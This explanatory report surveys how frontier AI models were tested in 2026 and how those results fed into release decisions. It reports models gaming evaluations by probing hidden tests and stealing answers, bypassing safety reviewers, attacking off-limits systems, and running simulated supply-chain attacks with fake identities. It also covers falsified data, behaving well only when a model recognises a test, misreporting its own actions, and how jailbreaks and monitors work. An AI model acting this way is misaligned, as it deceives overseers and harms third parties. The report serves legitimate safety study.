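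In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 tasks, some of which take a person a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

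METR then had to decide how to score those runs, and its answer changed the result by more than a factor of twenty.

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing: METR leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

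None of these rules is obviously right. Counting a cheating run as a failure could put the horizon too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did, and stealing the answer to a ten-hour task takes a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval is equivalent to more than five years of full-time work.

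The usual rule at least allows comparison with earlier models, because METR scored those the same way. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and adds that the amount of cheating can depend on the wording of the prompts and tasks.

METR nonetheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because the test had not produced a usable number, METR relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but the comparison with a threshold, which should have been the simplest step of the evaluation, depended on expert judgement that drew partly on the developer's own figures.

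### Objections to the tests

Critics point out that a score only shows what the testers managed to get out of the model. AISI's own results are good evidence for this. For its short hacking puzzles, the institute limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) so that it can compare models over time. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles every time under the limit, and it solved the sixth every time as well when the limit was removed. On The Last Ones, scores were still rising when the budget of 100 million tokens ran out. Results like these are lower bounds, and it is unknown how far they fall below the models' true ability.

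A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do, which is useful as long as people treat it as one. A high score shows that the ability exists, even if the elicitation was poor. When a score is low, testers can add a safety margin and record what they tried, so that readers can judge whether a determined attacker would do much better. This approach is reasonable for the weeks around a release but becomes weaker later, because outsiders may spend months building tools that the original testers did not have. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, and better prompts may not fix that.

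The objection that stand-ins may not track harm is harder to answer. In biology, different stand-ins have given different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outperformed both experts and novices who had only the internet on computer-based tasks. In the physical laboratory, Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between novices with models and those with only the internet. The computer-based tasks leave out the manual work. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and joining the separate steps into one project, among other things, and 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Some of these omissions make a model look more dangerous than it is, and others make it look less dangerous.

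Even a perfect measure of uplift in the laboratory would not show how much more likely an actual outbreak becomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. That estimate is an informed guess that no experiment could confirm.

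Testers answer that they can screen models with cheap stand-ins, then use tests closer to the real harm when a model passes. AISI plans simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to intruders. More realistic tests of laboratory help are appearing too. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which agents must interpret raw experimental data, although OpenAI built it to measure usefulness to scientists rather than danger. More realistic tests require fewer inferences about real-world harm, but they cost more and take longer to build, so a developer in a hurry will have fewer of them.

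Another problem is contamination. Once test questions are on the internet, they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model can then score well because it has seen the answers. In a test for dangerous capabilities, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer mistake than underestimating the danger. But once testers suspect that high scores come from memory, they may dismiss a high score that reflects a real capability.

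The standard remedy is to keep the questions or the answers private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a voluntary programme that tests models on "blind" data, which developers have not seen (Defense One, 2026). The programme begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet help with dangerous capabilities. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking their quality. And it does not stop a model from looking up answers during the test or finding solution files left in the test environment. To address this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends cutting internet access where the task doesn't need it and scanning the records of each run for signs of cheating.

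### What a published result should include

Readers can only weigh these problems if developers publish the details, and often they don't. McCaslin and colleagues write that developers' reports frequently omit basic information about their methods, and that some use altered versions of published benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes. Their reporting standard, STREAM, lists 28 criteria. Under it, developers should report the number of questions, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They should also state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the testers set those limits before they saw the results. The standard also covers the circumstances of the release decision, including how long staff had to interpret the results and whether they disagreed.

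Because some of this information could help an attacker, STREAM allows the developer to give those details to an independent body, such as AISI, and print a statement from that body in the report.

Official guidance has moved in the same direction during 2026. The network of government institutes wants evaluators to publish confidence intervals or similar measures, run each question several times and read the transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until 31 March, gives similar advice for the United States. In a separate February report, NIST used 22 models and three popular benchmarks to show how testers can estimate a model's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

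Most of this guidance covers automated question-and-answer tests. The network's document excludes uplift trials and agentic tests, although it notes that much of its advice also applies to the agentic ones. STREAM's first version focuses on chemical and biological benchmarks and has only preliminary notes on uplift trials. The standards are therefore least developed for the tests that come closest to real harm, including all three of the examples here. STREAM also covers only how well a test is reported, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer can fully meet the standard while describing a badly flawed test.

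## Testing safeguards and the model's own behaviour

In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). OpenAI had already released both models, but for the test AISI had disabled the safeguards that limit what ordinary users can make them do. A criminal with the released version would have to get past those safeguards, find a way into a real network and avoid its defenders. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, doubts that these barriers would meaningfully stop an attack.

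Once a capability evaluation shows that a model could do serious harm, its developer can no longer argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer may still have good reason to release it, because defenders can use the same ability. The case for release then depends on whether the protections prevent misuse and whether the model does harm that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cyber safeguards designed around these two dangers. Safeguard evaluations test the protections, and behaviour evaluations test what the model tends to do when it acts on its own.

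### How much effort an attacker needs

Developers usually protect a model in layers. They train it to refuse harmful requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and close accounts that show signs of misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the bare model and the complete system. Customers use the complete system, but testing the bare model shows how much the protection depends on the outer layers.

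OpenAI tested the bare GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. Another AI model wrote the prompts. Half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, because a model may learn to resist only the attacks it was trained on.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

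If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those 15-attempt results would imply a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt against Astra and 2.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker making 100 attempts would then succeed about 45% of the time against Astra and 88% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The real figures would be lower if a few scenarios were easy and the rest nearly impossible, because extra attempts would add little. They would be higher if the attacker learned from each failure. OpenAI also gives results for 1 and 10 attempts, which help show how quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

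How much a single successful attack matters depends on the threat. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about one bad answer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to make each step harder. A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, undermines this approach because one person can develop it and share it with others. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

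Human experts find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts would miss. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, probed ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI found two new security flaws and at first thought that OpenAI's other defences made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, which worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI presents the case as a success for outside testing, but CAISI was examining a product that had already been released, so the checks before launch had missed the flaws.

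Safeguards can also get worse from one model to the next, so a developer can't rely on an earlier model's test results. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI found regressions in GPT-6.2 Astra's jailbreak resistance and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses.

Most of these layers disappear when a developer publishes the weights. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on biological models in October and found it effective, but the effect may not last if someone trains the model further.

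### What single questions miss

In many safety tests, the tester sends one harmful request and records whether the model refuses. Cisco, which sells security products and so has an interest in finding weaknesses, compared this method with attacks that continue over several messages, using 15 models from five companies. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the longer attacks raised the success rate from about 18% to 73% against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from the low single digits to nearly 25% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from the low single digits to 11–16% against Anthropic's Claude models.

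Longer attacks did not always work better, though. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high failure rate on single prompts but the lowest of any model, about 8%, in conversation. A single-prompt score can therefore overstate a model's vulnerability as well as understate it, and a buyer who used it to rank the models would get the order wrong.

In a paper published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question seems harmless, but together they reveal a romance scam aimed at vulnerable people. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic recommends grading the whole conversation and failing the model if any reply is inappropriate. A second AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model, so the conversation can develop differently each time.

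The paper also criticises refusal rates, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well yet fail to help people in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate questions while withholding operational details that would help an attacker. It therefore recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. OpenAI already reported both for Astra.

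Testing models over multi-turn conversations is sound, but it makes scores harder to compare. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model would fail about 5% of five-reply conversations and 18% of twenty-reply ones. Evaluators therefore need to report conversation length with their results. The simulated user may also be less inventive than a real criminal.

Grading is another weak point when the judge is an AI model. Anthropic warns that such judges can favour longer answers or models from their own company, and may pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. It recommends checking the judges against human experts. Even the order of answer options can change a result, which helps explain Anthropic's remark that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

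### Putting a model in a tempting situation

Many behaviour evaluations test what the model does when nobody is trying to trick it. Testers give it an ordinary task, add an obstacle and leave open a forbidden route around it. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model takes that route.

OpenAI built several such tests for Astra. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked a command as unsafe, and the model can stop, look for a safer method or try to get the command through anyway. In another, it meets an access warning in a workplace system. In a third, it gets some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, with an answer planted in a nearby system it has no permission to attack, much like the situation that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI also gave the model ambiguous instructions for work in email, sales and project-management software.

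| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around the reviewer's block | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked the off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, without instructions on when to ask the user | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match the off-limits test, although its training penalises cheating in general. The result of zero is therefore some evidence that the training against cheating carried over to a new situation. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted systems during unusually hard tasks.

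A scenario can test only a situation that somebody thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) accepted that evaluators who put in enough effort could assess some misuse risks, but argued that evaluations could not robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. Testers can rely less on their imagination by using real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had both models produce that step again, with another AI model supplying the tool responses. A monitoring program then flagged serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

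Astra received 34 such flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access key and used it to read messages without asking. Astra was flagged in about one task in 1,600, so a company that gave it a million similar tasks could expect more than 600 flagged cases. However, OpenAI's staff use the model differently from customers, and OpenAI considers the result a better guide to internal use than to public release.

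### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

Real incidents, including one in AISI's own testing, prompted the institute to test GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in 2026, AISI had run seven models on its simulated networks with live internet access, and some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it the most surprising part of the report that AISI had given the agents live access deliberately. He was not surprised that they attacked real targets, because AISI had also disabled the cyber classifiers.

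The new evaluation recreated this kind of situation in simulation. Before Astra's release, AISI gave it hard hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything the agent did and saw, so the agent could not reach any real system. AISI again switched off the classifiers.

GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. These were supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive simulated developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

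Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked, so Astra was more careful in that respect, though it was more harmful in another.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's report, gives AISI's count as 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly. AISI later reported that Astra still occasionally completed an attack after being told that only the listed local systems were in scope. The 12% and 29.2% rates each apply to a particular version of the test, and they are too far apart for either to be Astra's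 general rate of breaking its limits.

The result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that Astra respects limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Skill may explain part of the difference, since a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model may give up or fail. The scenarios also differ, and a model can learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning the general rule. The version that OpenAI released in September has the classifiers on and is supposed to block such attacks. AISI thought that isolation and monitoring might also be necessary, and that both could become less reliable as models improve.

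### When the model knows it is a test

A behaviour evaluation is useful only if the model would act the same way in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this doubtful. Testers usually measure it by having another AI model read the reasoning that the tested model writes before it acts, then counting the runs in which the tested model mentions that the situation may be a test.

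In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental OpenAI training run. Their study also found evidence that models took fewer covert actions because they believed they were in a test.

In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, the rate was 9.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model had the higher rate in each comparison, but percentages from different tests are not comparable because some scenarios are more obviously artificial than others.

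A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about what the model is doing than its predecessors' did, so Transformer suggests that the true rate of test awareness may be even higher.

Test awareness weakens the evidence because, in a test it recognises, a model that behaves well only when graded looks the same as one that always behaves well. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 runs. By the 3/n rule for zero events, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If the model recognised the test in half of the runs, only the other 500 are evidence about real use, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognised the test in 95% of them, 50 runs remain and the limit is about 6%. Testers don't know which case applies because they can count only the awareness that the model puts into words.

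In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo judged that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way, because it had only three days for testing and the rate of awareness of being tested was high. When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that voiced awareness explains the improvement, but it doesn't rule out unvoiced awareness.

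A model's awareness that it may be in a test also makes bad results harder to interpret. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it correctly spotted some inaccuracies. If it attacks only targets that it knows are fake, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. But a model that attacks whatever it believes is fake is dangerous if it is sometimes wrong. In earlier real incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then went beyond their permitted limits.

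Low scores on capability evaluations are also open to doubt, because the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

### More realistic tests, internal evidence and monitoring

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's replay does this by starting from real conversations. To check how realistic the replays were, OpenAI showed another AI model pairs of real and replayed work and asked which was real. The judge chose the replayed version 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% of the original conversations. A mixture of models produced the originals, so part of the difference may come from Astra itself.

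AI models can recognise a test from small details. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform and took steps to hide the agent's location from it. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Some testing software now lets the AI that plays the user go back and try another approach when the model voices suspicion. This keeps the conversation going, but the model may still suspect a test without saying so.

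Making a test safer can make it less realistic. Live internet access is the most realistic setting, but it led to AISI's own incident. A simulated internet is safe but contains mistakes that a capable model can notice. Recreating past incidents makes tests more realistic, and AISI believes it can scale up this method substantially. It also acknowledges that a full assessment requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, which it calls an urgent and open technical question.

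Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numerical values a neural network produces as it works. Some patterns in these values may correspond to the recognition of a test. If researchers can identify such a pattern, they can look for awareness that the model never puts into words. They can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which would be better evidence than a count of remarks that suggest it suspects a test. However, it is difficult to know that the pattern means what they think it does, and that suppressing it has not disturbed something else. OpenAI is investigating activation-based monitoring as an alternative to reading the model's reasoning, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, but this monitoring has not yet replaced the older method.

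Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem because it observes what the model does in real use. OpenAI now monitors all public use of Astra that involves tools, and the monitoring system can intervene when it detects severe misbehaviour. Anthropic has extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier models as agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

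Monitors can miss subtle misconduct. OpenAI expects that many highly destructive actions would be conspicuous enough to catch from the actions alone, but a model that deliberately does poor safety research may look like one that made an honest mistake. OpenAI therefore treats the model's own good conduct as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. This makes the behaviour tests before release more important, even as their results become harder to trust.

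## From test results to a release decision

Developers turn test results into release decisions with a safety framework, a published document that sets out which abilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them and what they will do when a model has them. Under most frameworks, if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. Companies began publishing these documents in September 2023. Sixteen developers promised one at the Seoul summit, four more joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve published frameworks in 2025. Several laws now require large developers to have one, but companies still choose most of its contents.

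### Thresholds, protections and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It covers three kinds of ability and sets two levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering of a biological threat without human help |
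| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

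Before OpenAI releases a model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company must also tighten security while it develops the model. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it must also add protection against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, even if OpenAI never plans a release. If the company has not yet specified what would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to halt further development.

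*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on GreaterWrong, calls the High cyber threshold vague and says it is very unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough. A release depends on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's own people make that judgment. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. In July 2026 OpenAI also moved its safety teams under its vice president of research, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The company argued that faster release cycles require closer coordination and that safety staff would get an earlier say in launches. The change also puts safety staff under a manager who is responsible for research progress.

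Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to sort models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own security and deployment standards. Since version 3.0, released in February 2026, it has relied more on a published list of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. The policy still has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research. The AI research threshold concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress, producing two years of advances at the 2018–2024 rate in one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that this means progress in what AI systems can do, rather than researchers' productivity. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

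Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case before external launch, and a corporate governance body judges whether the case is adequate. For the levels that concern advanced AI research, the company extended this review to large-scale internal use. All three companies make the final decision internally.

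### "Below the threshold" and "not shown to be above it"

A test can provide evidence that a model is below a threshold or above it, or it can be inconclusive. A weak or carelessly run test will be inconclusive for almost any model, yet people often treat an inconclusive result as good news because nobody has demonstrated the danger.

To claim that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to allow for chance and for abilities the testers failed to draw out. The claim requires that U + m < T, where T is the threshold, U is the upper limit of the confidence interval for the model's success rate, and m is a margin for those missed abilities. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a simulated attack, and the model succeeds in 5 of 20 runs. The observed rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 47%. Without a margin, the claim holds. If the developer adds 10 percentage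 points because attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did, the total is 57%, and the developer can't make the claim.

With 25 successes in 100 runs, the upper limit would be about 34%, or 44% with the margin, and the claim would hold again. More runs reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they can't show whether 10 points was the right margin, which is a judgement about future attackers.

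Developers have struggled to set safety margins. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached the dangerous level. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead and changed the policy to say so. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. When a model may be deliberately underperforming, OpenAI's framework requires testers to either overcome the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

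The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is mixed. A company can wait to strengthen its protections until it has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can strengthen them by default unless it has shown that the model is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This is a sensible compromise, but it makes the decision depend on the quality of an argument rather than on a test score.

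### Safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases to make such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The standard definition in safety engineering, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The claim states what is safe and under which conditions. The evidence consists of test results, records and design facts. The argument, which a list of scores leaves out, explains why the evidence supports the claim.

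For a model with strong hacking skills, the main claim might be that releasing it on the company's own servers, with its strongest cyber functions restricted, does not create an unacceptable risk of severe harm. The developer would argue that severe harm requires a malicious user, a model acting on its own, or someone who has stolen the weights, and that it has made each of these unlikely. Much of the evidence in this example comes from OpenAI's published account of GPT-6 Astra.

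| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users can't get serious help with attacks | Refusals in jailbreak tests, classifiers, account bans | A trick that defeats several layers at once |
| The model doesn't attack targets on its own | No attempts in a test with an off-limits system; monitors that can stop a task | AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks; awareness of being tested |
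| Nobody can steal the weights | Encryption, restricted access | An intrusion that nobody notices |
| People with full access use it for defence | A small initial group of testers | A tester's stolen account |

The table makes gaps easier to find, as its first row shows. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so 8.5% got past the model. If classifiers independently caught 95% of those, only about 0.4% would succeed. If the same jailbreaks also got past the classifiers, up to 8.5% could succeed. A good safety case would have to show how often the same requests get past both layers, which separate test scores can't show.

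The claim also holds only for its stated setting, and would collapse if OpenAI published Astra's weights.

### GPT-6 Astra: 7 August to 3 September 2026

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from its latest internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). All its earlier models had stayed at High. Without waiting for proof that Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted its access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

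On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI also promised to revise its framework, and Constantin (2026) reported the planned revision the same day in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

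*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the designation on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. A perfect score reveals little about how much further the ability goes, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also used several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of the machine.

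The expert work is the better evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in well-defended systems. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" such systems, and its published examples are one browser and one operating system. The company extrapolated from these two examples in the cautious direction.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It judged that its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk, though it expected them to obstruct some legitimate work. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Fortune (2026), Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level.

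OpenAI may not have followed its own framework, which required it to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard. Some training continued under stricter controls throughout August. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, and that the new controls were in place by the time it did. The posts list the measures taken but don't give a general Critical standard that an outsider could use to check them. The process led to real delay and restrictions, but OpenAI was writing the requirements while trying to meet them.

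### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. The new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests, which measure how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further.

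OpenAI released the model that crossed its highest cyber threshold but shelved one that had got worse at following instructions. This can make sense because restricted access and classifiers can limit what a user does with a dangerous skill, whereas a model that misreports its own actions also undermines monitoring. None of the three abilities OpenAI tracks covers anything like deceiving users, so the decision to shelve the second model relied on judgement about behaviour tests rather than a capability threshold.

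The case is weak evidence of how OpenAI would act under pressure, because the decision served both safety and sales. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users.

In its decision on Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, the threshold for novel ones. The decision depended on the claim that the model had not reached CB-2, which is hard to support and has to rest on proxies and expert opinion. Anthropic had also reworded the CB-2 threshold in May to match the threat better. The change may well have improved the threshold, but it also means that whether a model reaches CB-2 depends on which version of the policy applies.

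### Companies that rewrite their own limits

Critics say a limit is weak if the company can change it, especially when keeping to it would be expensive. Anthropic's policy is the best-known example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

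According to MarketNews, Anthropic gave several reasons for the new policy. The thresholds had turned out to be blurrier than expected, governments were slow to regulate, and a company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels alone. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

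In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He reads the new text as built around flexibility, so its exact words matter less than before.

The disagreement is about what a pause by one company achieves. Anthropic's argument has force, because if less careful rivals would simply take the lead, a careful company that paused would lose influence without making the world safer. But any company can choose to pause without a policy. The original pledge was valuable because it would bind the company even when pausing hurt it, and in a close race a rival is nearly always near enough to excuse carrying on.

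Other changes have been smaller. Anthropic's 2024 review found that one round of tests had finished three days after the policy's three-month deadline, and the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but OpenAI must say so publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same revision removed mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks. Harmful manipulation does appear in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document the company wrote to meet its legal duties.

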